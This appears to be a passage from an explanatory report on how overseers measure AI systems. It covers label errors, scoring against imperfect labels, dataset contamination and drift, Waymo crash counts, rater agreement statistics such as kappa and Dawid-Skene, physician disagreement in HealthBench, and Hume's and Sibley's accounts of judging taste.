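- **A random sample** estimates the error rate. The audit of *CROWD* (2026), a collection of dashcam videos, drew 225 segments at random within each continent and time of day. Reviewers found none whose start or end needed correcting, which gives a 95 per cent interval of 0 to 1.7 per cent for the error rate.
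- **A targeted sample** finds errors to fix. Penquitt and colleagues tested several ways of choosing what to review, and a simple one did best: list the objects that a detector reports but the labels lack, and start with those the detector is most confident about. On KITTI, 57 per cent of the items flagged in this way were real label errors, and together they made up 62 per cent of all the errors.

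The targeted sample can't replace the random one, because it misses every error on which the detector and the labels agree.

### Scoring against imperfect labels

Suppose that 10 per cent of the labels in a yes-or-no task are wrong. A system that is always right will then score only 90 per cent. More generally, let a be the system's true accuracy and e the share of wrong labels, and suppose that the system's mistakes are independent of the labellers'. The system matches the label when both are right or both are wrong, so

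score = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e.

For a system that is right 95 per cent of the time, this gives 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86. The formula fails if the system has learned to make the labellers' mistakes:

| System | True accuracy | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 100% | 90% |
| Right 95% of the time, with independent mistakes | 95% | 86% |
| Copies the labellers, mistakes included | 90% | 100% |

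The worst of the three systems gets the highest score. An overseer who knows the error rate can at least notice that something is wrong, because a system can score clearly above 90 per cent only if it shares some of the labellers' mistakes.

Something close to this has happened with ImageNet. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) rescored 13 models on corrected labels for 625 of the classes. PaliGemma 2, a general model for images and text, gained 10.8 points, while EVA-02, the top-scoring classifier trained on ImageNet's own labels, lost 0.1. Part of the general models' gain comes from more lenient scoring, which accepts any labelled object in the picture. The annotators had also seen another model's suggestions, which may have favoured similar models.

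The copying is also visible in their figures. The new annotators rejected the original label for another on 9.5 per cent of images. EVA-02 gave the rejected label on about six in ten of these images, and GPT-4o on nearly four in ten. Independent mistakes would almost never coincide among 1,000 classes. Even the errors of GPT-4o, the general model, were therefore far from independent of the original labellers', perhaps because both confuse the same similar-looking classes.

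KITTI shows a similar pattern. The three detectors trained on its original labels scored between 65 and 79 out of 100 against those labels, but only about 27 against the new ones. Grounding DINO, a general detector not trained on the original labels, rose from 29 to 39 and moved from fourth place to first. Penquitt and colleagues describe model rankings as largely stable across their datasets, which is fair for the two datasets of everyday scenes but not for KITTI.

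Chance adds a further error, which depends on the number of cases. For a score p on n independent cases, the 95 per cent interval extends about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) on either side of p. With 500 cases and a score of 88 per cent, that is 2.8 points, so the interval runs from about 85 to 91 per cent. This range includes both the perfect system's 90 and the weaker system's 86, so the test can't distinguish them. Halving the interval's width takes four times as many cases.

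An overseer needs far more cases to measure rare failures. If a system makes no mistakes in n independent cases, the upper limit on its failure rate at 95 per cent confidence is about 3/n. With 3,000 cases the limit is 0.1 per cent, because a system that failed that often would still make no mistakes in 3,000 cases about one time in twenty. Frames from a single drive aren't independent of one another, so the *CROWD* audit took at most one segment from each uploaded video.

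The labels also have to be much more accurate than usual. If 10 per cent are wrong, a perfect system will seem to fail about 300 of the 3,000 cases, and someone will have to check each one. If a system matches every label, including the wrong ones, that is a reason to suspect it copied them.

### Contamination, drift and gaps in coverage

A reference dataset loses value once developers can train on its answers, so overseers should keep part of it secret. Abrecht and colleagues recommend a test set that developers never receive, but they note that even this set leaks a little information whenever someone scores a model on it, since developers can use the result to choose their next change. Limiting the number of attempts and continuing to add new cases both help.

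Near-duplicates can also cause leaks. If frames from one video end up in both the training and the test data, a system can do well on the test by remembering the scene. Cityscapes, another driving dataset, avoided this by assigning each city to only one part of the data. Contamination shows when a system does clearly better on the public cases than on secret or newly collected cases of the same kind.

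It also helps if someone other than the developer holds the secret part and reports the score. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered about 100,000 published results and found that only one party had reported a score for 98.2 per cent of model-benchmark pairs. Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the study's 5 per cent threshold about half the time. Different test settings may explain some of these differences, but a reader who has only one report can't tell.

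Drift means that the cases in use change while the dataset stays the same. Seasons, ageing cameras and new kinds of vehicle can cause it. The score on the old dataset won't reveal drift, so overseers have to label a new random sample at intervals and check whether the score has fallen. With 500 cases in each sample and scores near 88 per cent, a fall of less than about 4 points could be chance.

Between samples, overseers must rely on indirect signs. For example, Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, describe how a moving car can compare its camera with another sensor and record when they disagree.

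Gaps in a dataset's coverage are hard to notice because missing cases can't lower the score. An overseer can look for them by listing the conditions of use, such as night, snow and roadworks for a driving dataset, and counting the cases for each. Having only five cases of a condition is not much better than having none. Labellers also reveal gaps when they often choose "none of these" for fresh samples, as they might have done when electric scooters first appeared. Some gaps are discovered only after an accident or a near miss.

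### When outcomes can replace labels

Sometimes overseers can count the outcomes of a system's actions instead of relying on labels. This works if the outcome is easy to recognise, arrives soon, happens often enough to count and has a fair comparison. It works much better for car crashes than for retinal screening, where it works badly because patients may lose their sight only years later and treatment changes the result.

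Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has compared its cars with human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles, up to June 2026. Sataua's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026), in Fortune, reports that the cars were in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) quotes the company's figure of 841 fewer such crashes. Together the two numbers imply that Waymo's cars were in about 185 injury crashes, where human drivers would have been in about 1,025. With counts this large, chance can't explain the difference.

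An independent study supports this. According to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over about 50 million miles. This is strong evidence that the cars are safer than human drivers on the roads they mostly use, and gathering it didn't require a definition of "pedestrian".

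Such a record provides less evidence about places and conditions that contribute few of the miles. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) identifies Austin as an exception to the average. The record also provides less evidence about freeways, since Waymo had allowed freeway driving in only five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026).

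In November 2026 California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several had driven into a construction closure. Waymo says that nobody was hurt and there were no collisions, so a regulator who looked only at a count of injury crashes would have missed these incidents.

Very rare events also can't be measured reliably. Human drivers in the United States have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles, or about 2.7 per 270 million. Even if the cars were no safer than people, they would have no fatal crashes over that distance about 7 per cent of the time.

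A crash count also doesn't show which part of the system failed. The detector may have missed a pedestrian, or it may have detected the pedestrian and the planning software braked too late. Engineers still need labelled images to find out which happened. The count describes only the software version that drove those miles, and later versions may behave differently. Overseers can collect crash counts only by putting the system on public roads, so they first need other evidence that its failures will be tolerable.

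## Measuring disagreement among human raters

When several people label the same cases, their disagreements can help show whether the task has one right answer or several defensible ones. An overseer therefore needs to know how much the raters disagree and why.

### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure is the share of cases on which two raters agree, but raters who approve most outputs will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Let P_o be the observed share of agreement, and P_e the share to expect if each rater kept the same approval rate but handed out approvals at random. Then

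κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose two raters agree on 80 of 100 outputs. If each approves 80 per cent, they would by chance both approve 64 per cent and both reject 4 per cent, so P_e is 0.68 and kappa is 0.12/0.32, or 0.375. If each approves half, P_e is 0.5 and kappa is 0.6.

| Each rater approves | Both approve | Both reject | They split | Kappa |
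|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 of 100 | 70 | 10 | 20 | 0.375 |
| 50 of 100 | 40 | 40 | 20 | 0.6 |

The lower figure reflects weak agreement on which outputs to reject. In the first row, 30 outputs were rejected by at least one rater, but only 10 by both. In the second, 60 were rejected by at least one rater and 40 by both. This matters to an overseer who relies on raters to catch bad outputs. Still, kappas from datasets with different approval rates are hard to compare, so a report should also give the raw agreement and the approval rates.

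Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of the raters' actual disagreement to the disagreement expected if all the labels were shuffled among the cases. It works with any number of raters, allows missing labels, and can treat a gap between four and five stars as a smaller disagreement than a gap between one and five. Ruiz, Agustoslu and Schwemmer (2025), in *Rethinking Ground Truth*, computed it for five questions about 300 TikTok posts. Alpha was 0.81 for whether a post was political, 0.48 for whether it was intolerant and 0.38 for whether it encouraged reflection. Following Krippendorff's suggestion, they used the conventional threshold of 0.667 for reliable labels.

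A low kappa or alpha coefficient doesn't show why raters disagreed. In *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of more than 110 works on annotator disagreement, Xu and Jurgens (2026) point out that these coefficients don't distinguish ambiguous cases from unreliable raters.

### Why raters disagree

Six causes are common, and they call for different remedies.

| Cause | How it shows | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
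| Slips | A rater answers differently when the same case comes back | More ratings per case, shorter sessions |
| Differing strictness | One rater approves many more of the same cases than another | Agree on a threshold, using examples close to it |
| Missing information | Written reasons rest on different guesses about the facts | Supply the facts, or allow "can't tell" |
| Unclear instructions | Written reasons show raters answering different questions | Rewrite the instructions |
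| Borderline cases | Many raters split, and individuals waver when asked again | Record the case as uncertain |
| Real differences of view | Many raters split, and individuals stand by their answers | Decide whose view should count, or keep them all |

Having raters judge the same items twice shows how often they slip. Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026), in *What Majority Labels Hide*, had three native speakers of each of three Arabic dialects judge whether YouTube comments were sexist. When 96 comments were repeated in later sessions, raters gave the same answer as before 93.4 per cent of the time on average (kappa 0.86). Two different raters agreed on only about 77 per cent of comments (kappa 0.53). If the repeated comments were typical, slips would make even two people with identical views differ on about 7 per cent of comments, which is less than a third of the 23 per cent on which pairs of raters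 differed.

Raters are much less consistent on some other tasks. Xu and Jurgens cite a study of four language tasks in which annotators contradicted themselves about a quarter of the time. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that the same person may judge differently under different working conditions, so it is worth recording when each rating took place and how long the session had lasted by then.

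Differences in strictness show up in how often each rater applies a label. In Bazaid and Zubiaga's study, one Moroccan rater called 33 per cent of comments sexist and another called 55 per cent sexist, so the two must have disagreed on at least 22 per cent of comments. The three Egyptian raters' rates were within 4 percentage points of one another. Carelessness is unlikely to explain the difference between the Moroccan raters, because every rater in the study scored at least 95 per cent on comments with a clear answer.

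#### Asking for reasons

*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) used written reasons to separate mistakes from defensible differences. Four raters read 500 pairs of statements and decided whether the first made the second true, made it false or left it open, a task known as natural language inference. They wrote a sentence to justify each label. At least a month later, each rater judged all the labels and reasons, including their own, without seeing who had written them. A label counted as an error if the rater who chose it now rejected every reason given for it. Removing these errors raised agreement, measured by alpha, from 0.35 to 0.50.

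Keeping only the labels that most of the other raters accepted raised alpha to 0.69, but part of that gain is automatic, because the rule discards labels that others dispute. The two rules can also conflict. In one pair, the first statement said a newspaper's price "might be as low as" 5 or 6 cents, and the second said it could be 5 dollars. One rater labeled the pair a contradiction but later rejected their own reason for that label, although two of the other three raters accepted it.

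Raters' written reasons can also reveal disagreement even when their labels match. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023) reports that in about 13 per cent of its data, raters chose the same label but understood the text differently. But raters need time to write reasons, and people can't always report accurately how they reached a decision.

In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) therefore inferred the reasons from the labels. Their data came from 123 people who had each rated the safety of a chatbot's replies in 350 conversations. The researchers fitted a short set of rules to each person's labels and compared it with rules fitted to experts' labels. Some people marked a conversation unsafe whenever the user said something harmful, even if the chatbot replied safely. They had misread the task,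 which was to judge only the reply. Others marked a reply unsafe when the chatbot changed the subject instead of objecting. The instructions didn't say whether changing the subject was good enough, so the remedy is to decide and add the answer to the instructions. Different rules can fit the same 350 labels, so an overseer should check the inferred rules with the raters.

Vague words in the instructions also cause disagreement. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) notes that annotators may share values but disagree about what "helpful" means, and recommends concrete criteria with examples. It also warns that annotators required to rate a trivial exchange, such as a greeting, may give a rating without having any preference.

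#### Adding raters

Adding more raters often fails to produce a clear majority, so slips can't be the only cause of disagreement. Choi (2026), in *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?*, analysed 3,113 pairs of statements with 100 labels each, from a collection of pairs chosen for their low agreement. In one pair, the first statement is that tourist offices can be very helpful, and the second is that some are very unhelpful. Of the 100 raters, 25 thought the second followed from the first, 26 thought it contradicted the first, and 49 thought neither. Such pairs are also hard to spot in advance. The presence of words such as "not", "every" and "most" explained only a few per cent of the variation in disagreement.

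An even split could mean that every rater is unsure, or that raters are sure of different answers. *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023) let raters choose more than one label for a pair of sentences. They chose just one in 83 per cent of responses, which suggests that most of the variation comes from differences between people.

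More raters also help when two graders disagree about a category. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026) describes a case in which a human and the study's original grader almost always agreed on whether an answer was wrong but not on how the reasoning had failed. The category may have been too vague for anyone to apply, or the original grader may have been an outlier. A second human can settle this, because if the two humans agree with each other, the category is usable and the original grader is the outlier.

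It can be hard to tell whether raters disagree because the instructions are unclear or because they hold different views. In one conversation from Oesterling and colleagues' data, a user insisted that the Earth was flat, and the chatbot replied kindly and moved on to Mount Everest. Millennial raters tended to judge this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. A clearer rule about false claims would make the labels agree, but whoever wrote the rule would be choosing between the two views.

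### One hidden truth, or one for each rater

A statistical model can estimate several of these causes together, but it needs an assumption about what the raters are trying to report. The classic model, which Dawid and Skene published in 1979, assumes that each case has one true label that nobody observes. Each rater has a table of error rates, such as how often they call a bad output good. Let z be the hidden label of a case, y_ij the label that rater j gives to case i, and a_j the error table of rater j. The method looks for the error tables that maximise

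Σ_i log Σ_z p(z) Π_j p(y_ij | z, a_j),

which makes the labels that people actually gave as likely as possible. In practice, a computer can start from the majority vote, estimate each rater's error rates against it, use those rates to revise the labels, and repeat until the labels settle.

The method can overrule a majority. Suppose it estimates that one rater is right 95 per cent of the time and two others are each right 60 per cent of the time. The first calls an output bad and the other two call it good. If good and bad outputs are equally common and the raters err independently, the odds that the output is bad are (0.95/0.05) ÷ (0.6/0.4)², or about 8 to 1.

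Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, drop the assumption of a single truth. In their model, the true answer of rater j for case i is

μ_ij = μ_i + δ_ij,

where μ_i is the interpretation that raters share and δ_ij is this rater's stable departure from it. The label also depends on three kinds of error: the difficulty of the case, the rater's general tendencies, and passing lapses such as those caused by fatigue. Suppose two people judge whether "You're being ridiculous" is offensive, and one always answers yes and the other always no. In Dawid and Skene's model at least one of them is wrong. In the newer model both can be right by their own standards, and an error is a failure to report one's own view. If each person rates each case only once, nobody can distinguish a stable departure from a lapse.

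Chew and colleagues propose a test of which assumption suits a dataset. If there is one truth and some cases are hard, most of the variation should lie between cases. If raters hold different truths, it should lie between raters, and particular pairs of raters should tend to accept each other's answers. They applied the test to Weber-Genzel and colleagues' data, modelling how often each rater accepted each label. The variance was 0.94 between cases, 1.16 between raters judging the labels, and 0.23 between particular pairs of judge and labeller. They conclude that individual truths describe the task better.

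The evidence for that conclusion is fairly weak. There were only four raters, and a large variance between judges may just mean that some are harder to satisfy. In four of the 16 pairs, raters judged their own labels, which they may accept more readily. Chew and colleagues also warn that two raters may agree because they share a shortcut, such as looking for words that appear in both statements. The safest reading is that difficult cases and differences between people both contributed.

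### Disagreement among physicians

HealthBench is a dataset for evaluating language models' answers to health questions. Physicians judge whether a model's response meets a written criterion, for example one about emergency referrals or asking for missing context. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians. These judgements covered 29,511 cases, each of which combines a question, a response and a criterion. The physicians disagreed on 22.5 per cent of the cases and judged the criterion met 77 per cent of the time, which gives a kappa of roughly 0.38, close to the first row of the worked example.

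Borgohain and Mariathas split the variance in physicians' yes-or-no judgements into parts. The criterion accounted for 15.8 per cent, because some criteria are harder to meet than others. The physician's strictness accounted for only 2.4 per cent, and removing the votes of seven outlying physicians lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points. They interpret the residual, 81.8 per cent, as noise in how physicians judge particular cases.

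That interpretation overstates the noise, because the model has no term for the case being rated. If every physician agrees that one response meets a criterion and another fails it, the difference between the two responses still goes into the residual.

The disagreement rate allows a rough correction. If two yes-or-no ratings of the same case differ with probability d, the average variance within a case is d/2. Here d is about 0.22, so the variance within a case is about 0.11. Strictness accounts for about 0.004 of that, which leaves about 0.106 for disagreement about the same case. The residual variance is 0.148, so the other 0.042, more than a quarter of it, comes from differences between responses that physicians agree are real.

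| Source of variance | Published share | Corrected share (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion | 15.8% | 16% |
| Physician's strictness | 2.4% | 2% |
| Differences between responses that physicians agree on | Included in the residual | 23% |
| Disagreement about the same case | 81.8% (whole residual) | 59% |

The 59 per cent still mixes slips, borderline cases and lasting differences of view, because no physician rated the same case twice. Slips could account for a large part of it. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who re-examined breast biopsies with abnormal cells repeated their own diagnosis only 53 per cent of the time.

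#### Missing context and medical ambiguity

For 8,526 of the cases, physicians had separately recorded whether the question left something uncertain and whether more information could resolve it.

| Uncertainty in the question | Cases | Physicians disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Only genuine medical ambiguity | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous phrasing | 3,420 | 28.0% |

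Missing context or ambiguous phrasing multiplied the odds of disagreement among physicians by 2.55, with a 95 per cent interval from 2.13 to 3.06. Uncertainty about the medicine itself made no detectable difference, perhaps because physicians who can't say which treatment is best can still agree that a good response should admit the uncertainty. When context is missing, each physician may imagine a different patient.

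The comparison doesn't prove that adding context would make raters agree. Criteria about seeking context had the highest disagreement rate of any group of criteria, 30 per cent, and they probably apply most often to questions that lack context. Some of the effect may come from those criteria rather than from the missing context. Even if full context lowered the third group's disagreement rate to 13 per cent, the rate across all these cases would fall only from about 19 per cent to 13.

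Borgohain and Mariathas also report that these categories explain only about 3 per cent of the variance in disagreement, and infer that much of the disagreement is structural. The low figure is weak evidence for that, because 94 per cent of HealthBench cases had exactly two ratings, which show only whether the two physicians agreed. Even someone who knew the exact chance of disagreement in every case could not predict most of these outcomes. A direct test would be to give physicians the same cases with the missing details filled in, and to ask some of them to rate a case twice.

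### One label or the whole distribution

Once several people have rated a case, an overseer can reduce their labels to one or keep the proportions. The argument for a single label is strongest when there is one right answer and raters make independent mistakes. Purificato, Bucarelli and colleagues (2025), in *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift*, work out the conditions under which no method of combining labels has a lower error rate than a majority vote. These conditions hold, for example, when equally reliable raters who err independently choose between two equally common labels. Majority voting is also easy to explain. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026) cites earlier studies in which majority voting outperformed models such as Dawid and Skene's when 10 to 20 fairly good annotators labelled each case.

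Keeping the proportions has drawbacks too. With three raters, a two-to-one vote is very weak evidence about the wider population, since the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of people who would vote with the majority runs from about 9 to 99 per cent. The proportions also reflect raters' slips and misunderstandings along with their considered views.

Plank (2022), in *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation*, argues that more than one label is often plausible, so discarding the variation loses information about the task. If two of three raters call a comment sexist, it gets the same majority label as a comment all three called sexist, and a model that agrees with the third rater is marked wrong. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) adds that majority voting can be unfair because it can overwrite the judgements of minority groups. Oesterling and colleagues found support for this in their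 chatbot data. For most demographic groups, they could identify conversations that the group judged unsafe but the overall majority judged safe.

Bazaid and Zubiaga trained models on the proportions of raters who chose each label. This barely changed accuracy against the majority label. It generally moved predictions closer to the raters' proportions on contested comments and further from them on unanimous ones. None of the models could reliably identify the contested comments, so an overseer could not use the models to decide which comments need a human reviewer.

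Ruiz and colleagues combined the two approaches by scoring models against the majority label for questions with an alpha of at least 0.667, and against the raters' proportions for the rest. The choice of score affected which model looked best. Two sizes of Google's Gemma 3 model did equally well at recognising political posts, but the smaller one came much closer to those proportions on intolerance.

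A threshold on alpha is a reasonable starting point for choosing between a single label and the proportion of raters who gave each answer, but the choice should depend on why the raters disagree. If repeat ratings show that accidental errors explain most of the disagreement, a single label is better. If raters stand by conflicting answers, the proportions represent their judgments more accurately, especially where taste legitimately differs. An overseer who stores every individual label can compute either, and even a system that must remove a comment or leave it up can send evenly split cases to a person.

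### When raters agree and are wrong

Neither kappa nor alpha compares the raters with the truth. Suppose two doctors review 100 medical summaries, of which 60 are sound, 20 have an obvious error and 20 omit something important that the patient said. Both doctors reject the obvious errors and approve everything else. Their kappa is 1, but they have approved half of the bad summaries.

People share biases like this in practice. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) notes that human ratings of chatbot answers often favour longer answers overall, even though individuals differ in how much detail they want. Dawid and Skene's method can strengthen such a bias. Raters who share the bias agree with one another, so the method estimates that they are reliable and gives less weight to the person who doesn't.

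Misreadings can be systematic too. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) examined all 91 conversations where most human annotators disagreed with most of a group of AI models about the intent. It found two kinds of mistake that the human annotators made repeatedly. A majority among the AI models doesn't establish who was right, since the models can share biases, but the disagreements helped the researchers choose which conversations to examine.

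To detect an error that the raters share, an overseer needs some cases whose answers don't depend on the raters' opinions. Xu and Jurgens cite a 2021 experiment in which untrained people did no better than chance at telling text by GPT-3, an early language model, from human writing. The researchers could measure this because they knew the source of each text. For the medical summaries, someone could delete an important remark from each of 20 sound summaries and mix the altered versions in with the others. If the doctors approve most of the altered summaries, their agreement on the others is weak evidence that those are complete.

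## Judging work where taste legitimately differs

Two readers can disagree about a short story without either being mistaken. One may admire its restraint while the other finds it cold, and each may give the same answer a month later. An overseer can report that certain readers preferred the story to certain alternatives, and that claim is true or false. They can't report that the story is good in the way they could report that an image contains a pedestrian. Two classic accounts of taste suggest how much more anyone can claim.

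### What critics and descriptions can establish

In *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), Hume points out that nobody thinks all tastes are equally good when two works differ greatly in quality, even though their equality seems to follow from the view that beauty exists only in the mind of the perceiver. Anyone who ranked the minor poet John Ogilby equal to Milton would seem as wrong as someone who thought a molehill as high as Tenerife. Hume's standard is the shared verdict of the best critics, who have good sense, sensitivity to small qualities, practice in the art, experience of comparing works, and freedom from prejudice.

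Hume illustrates delicacy of taste with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste a barrel of wine and call it good, but one notices a slight taste of leather and the other a slight taste of iron. People laugh at both until someone empties the barrel and finds a key on a leather strap. An overseer can test raters in a similar way by planting small faults, such as a character whose age changes between chapters. Finding the key confirms that the wine contained traces of leather and iron, but it doesn't settle how much they spoil the wine. Two tasters who notice the same trace may still disagree about that.

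Hume accepts that some differences remain even among good critics, because temperaments and customs vary. A reader may prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty. When a difference is "blameless on both sides", he thinks it pointless to look for a standard to settle the matter. An overseer who follows him would first check whether inexperience, haste or prejudice explains a disagreement, and keep both answers if none does. Hume also notes that florid writing can please at first but soon grow tiresome, so raters who read each output once, quickly, may reward it.

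A weakness of Hume's account is that people may find it hard to recognise the right critics without already trusting their taste. Hume replies that whether someone has the required qualities is a question of fact. That is plausible for how much practice a critic has had, but he thinks the best test of delicacy is a person's response to works admired across many nations and ages, and a new kind of work has no such examples.

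Sibley (1959) argues in *Aesthetic Concepts* that a description of a work's visible features, such as its colours and lines, can never prove that it has an aesthetic quality such as delicacy. Anyone with normal eyesight can see that a painting has pale colours and curving lines, but it takes taste to see that it is delicate. The painting is delicate because of its particular colours and lines, but another painting could fit the same description and be insipid.

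Many everyday words lack a strict definition, but in "Aesthetic Concepts" Frank Sibley argues that aesthetic terms are looser still. Skill at chess can only count in favour of calling someone intelligent, and enough facts of that kind settle the matter. But regular metre and rhyme may give one poem its power and make another monotonous. A description can still rule out an aesthetic term. For example, a picture that consists only of pale blue and grey bars on a fawn ground can't be garish. Aesthetic qualities can therefore be only partly specified.

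Sibley also imagines someone without taste who works out rules by observation. This person would often say the right thing, but a slight change to a work could make the rules give the wrong answer. An automatic score for good writing can fail in the same way. If it agrees with critics on one set of stories, that is only weak evidence that it will agree with them on stories of another kind.

*Death of the Novel(ty)* (Saakyan, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested one such score, which measures creativity by how rarely a text's word sequences occur in a huge collection of other texts. Twenty-six professional writers judged expressions from human and AI fiction, and an expression counted as creative if a writer found it original, meaningful and right for its context. Rarer expressions were more likely to count as creative, but writers still rejected about 91 per cent of the rarest quarter. The rare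 phrases they rejected included "a whisper that embarrassed the chairs", written by OpenAI's GPT-5. A writer found "Even when you're here, you're not here" creative, although its wording is common. The study tested only one feature, so it illustrates Sibley's argument but doesn't prove it.

### Whose taste to use

An overseer who needs a verdict has to choose whose taste it will represent.

| Judges | Claim the result can support | Main weakness |
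|---|---|---|
| A panel of experts | Experienced practitioners prefer A | They may share a fashion |
| The general public | More people choose A than B | A slight average preference can hide strong opposite ones |
| The individual user | This person prefers A | One person supplies few ratings, and they vary from week to week |

Psychologists who study creativity often use a panel of judges. In the Consensual Assessment Technique, which Teresa Amabile developed in the early 1980s, people with experience in a field independently rate a set of works without a list of criteria. They see the works in random order and rate them relative to one another, not against the field's masterpieces. If the judges agree well enough, the researcher averages their scores. The technique fits Sibley's argument because nobody has to define creativity, but the judges' agreement may only reflect a shared fashion.

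The panel also needs to be large enough. In Saakyan and colleagues' data, about three writers judged each expression. Only 9 per cent of judgements of the rarest expressions were favourable, but 21 per cent of those expressions received at least one favourable judgement. So when one writer found a rare expression creative, the others usually did not. Like Hume's wine-tasters, they may have been noticing different things.

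Experts and the public can reach opposite verdicts. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) compared AI-written excerpts with excerpts by expert human writers. The judges were 28 readers trained in Master of Fine Arts (MFA) creative writing programmes and 516 college-educated general readers. They made 10,920 choices between two excerpts. When the AI models worked only from a prompt, the MFA readers strongly preferred the human excerpts for writing quality. The odds ratio for choosing AI was 0.13 (95 per cent interval 0.06 to 0.28), roughly an eightfold preference for the human writers. General readers leaned towards AI, with an odds ratio of 1.82 (1.53 to 2.15).

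The general readers hardly agreed with one another about writing quality, however, either because their tastes differed or because many had no strong preference. Their kappa was 0.08, against 0.41 for the MFA readers. Their slight lean towards AI writing is clear only because there were so many of them, so "the public prefers AI writing" would be a poor summary.

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) analyses majority votes from a similar comparison. With prompted models, experts chose the human excerpt for quality in 82.7 per cent of comparisons and general readers in 44 per cent. After the models were trained further on a particular author's books, the figures fell to about 38 and 31 per cent, so both groups now preferred AI. Perhaps the experts had been judging the writing itself, and the training removed clichés and awkward phrases that had put them off. Or perhaps they had been marking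 down anything they recognised as AI writing, whatever its quality, and could no longer recognise it.

Who should judge the work depends on its purpose. A literary magazine might reasonably rely on editors, while the maker of an app that writes bedtime stories should ask parents and children. Overseers should name the group they chose beside the score in their report.

### Predicting one person's taste

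When an output is for one person, that person is the natural judge, but few people want to rate hundreds of outputs. Developers can try to predict the ratings instead. In *AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment*, Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi (2026) had 30 people in their twenties rate 300 photographs from 1 to 5 and answer 35 questions from an AI interviewer about their tastes. The team used 255 of each person's ratings to build an AI system for that person and the other 45 to test it. Five other participants also predicted each person's 45 ratings after studying that person's other 255 ratings and a summary of the interview. At least two weeks after the first session, everyone rated the 45 photographs again.

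The AI system came closest to the original ratings, with an average error of about 0.55 points. People's own later ratings were further off, and the other participants' predictions were worst. For 22 of the 30 people, the system was more accurate than the best of the five human predictors. The human predictors tended to err in the direction of their own ratings, which suggests that they partly mistook their own taste for someone else's.

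On average, the interview reduced error only slightly, from 0.561 for a neural network trained on the ratings alone to 0.549 for the full system. For photographs that people had given the top mark, though, the full system's error was 21 per cent lower. The participants were few, young and mostly male, and they rated only photographs. Individual taste can also be much harder to predict than this. In *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments*, Bethi, Jhade and colleagues (2026) used five people's ratings of 477 paintings and predicted the average rating far better than any one person's. They suspect this was because the ratings were noisy and there was too little data for each person. A developer who aims for accuracy may therefore end up predicting an average taste that no user has.

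#### Why an AI can seem closer than another person

Another result appears to show that AI models understand people's taste better than other people do. *Interoceptive Divergence in Aesthetic Evaluation and Implications for Human-AI Alignment* (Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi, 2026) used ratings from 511 people, who had scored the beauty of 347 photographs from 1 to 9, with at least 12 raters per photograph. Three AI models from 2024 and 2025 scored the same photographs. On average, a person's score for a photograph was closer to each model's score than to another person's.

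This pattern can arise without any insight into taste. Suppose people's ratings of a photograph vary independently around their average, with standard deviation σ. One person typically differs from the average by σ. Two people typically differ from each other by

√(σ² + σ²) = √2 σ ≈ 1.41σ,

because both ratings depart from the average. A model that always gave the average rating would therefore be closer to each person than another person would be, even if it knew nothing about either of them. In the study, the average of the human ratings was indeed closer to individuals than any model was.

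A model can come closer to a person's rating than another person would, even if it doesn't match the human average. The AI scores were about 1.3 to 1.4 points above that average. If σ were 2 points, a model that always gave the average plus 1.35 would typically miss a person's rating by √(2² + 1.35²), or about 2.4 points, while another person would miss it by about 2.8.

The calculation is the same whether ratings differ because of taste, passing moods or different ways of using a nine-point scale. To show that taste is responsible, researchers would need repeat ratings and a correction for how generously each person scores. The arithmetic also helps to explain how an AI system could predict a person's rating better than that person's own later rating does, even without knowing their settled tastes better than they do. Both of the person's ratings include passing fluctuations, while a steady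 prediction adds no fluctuation of its own.

### Beliefs about who made the work

Hume requires critics to set aside friendship or enmity towards the author. With AI output, the corresponding problem is raters' beliefs about whether a person made it. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, analysed an online test in which 11,123 people judged whether a human or an AI had made each of 50 pictures. AI had made 26 of them, and the median score was 60 per cent correct. Afterwards people named a favourite picture, and 9,152 of them had also judged who made that picture.

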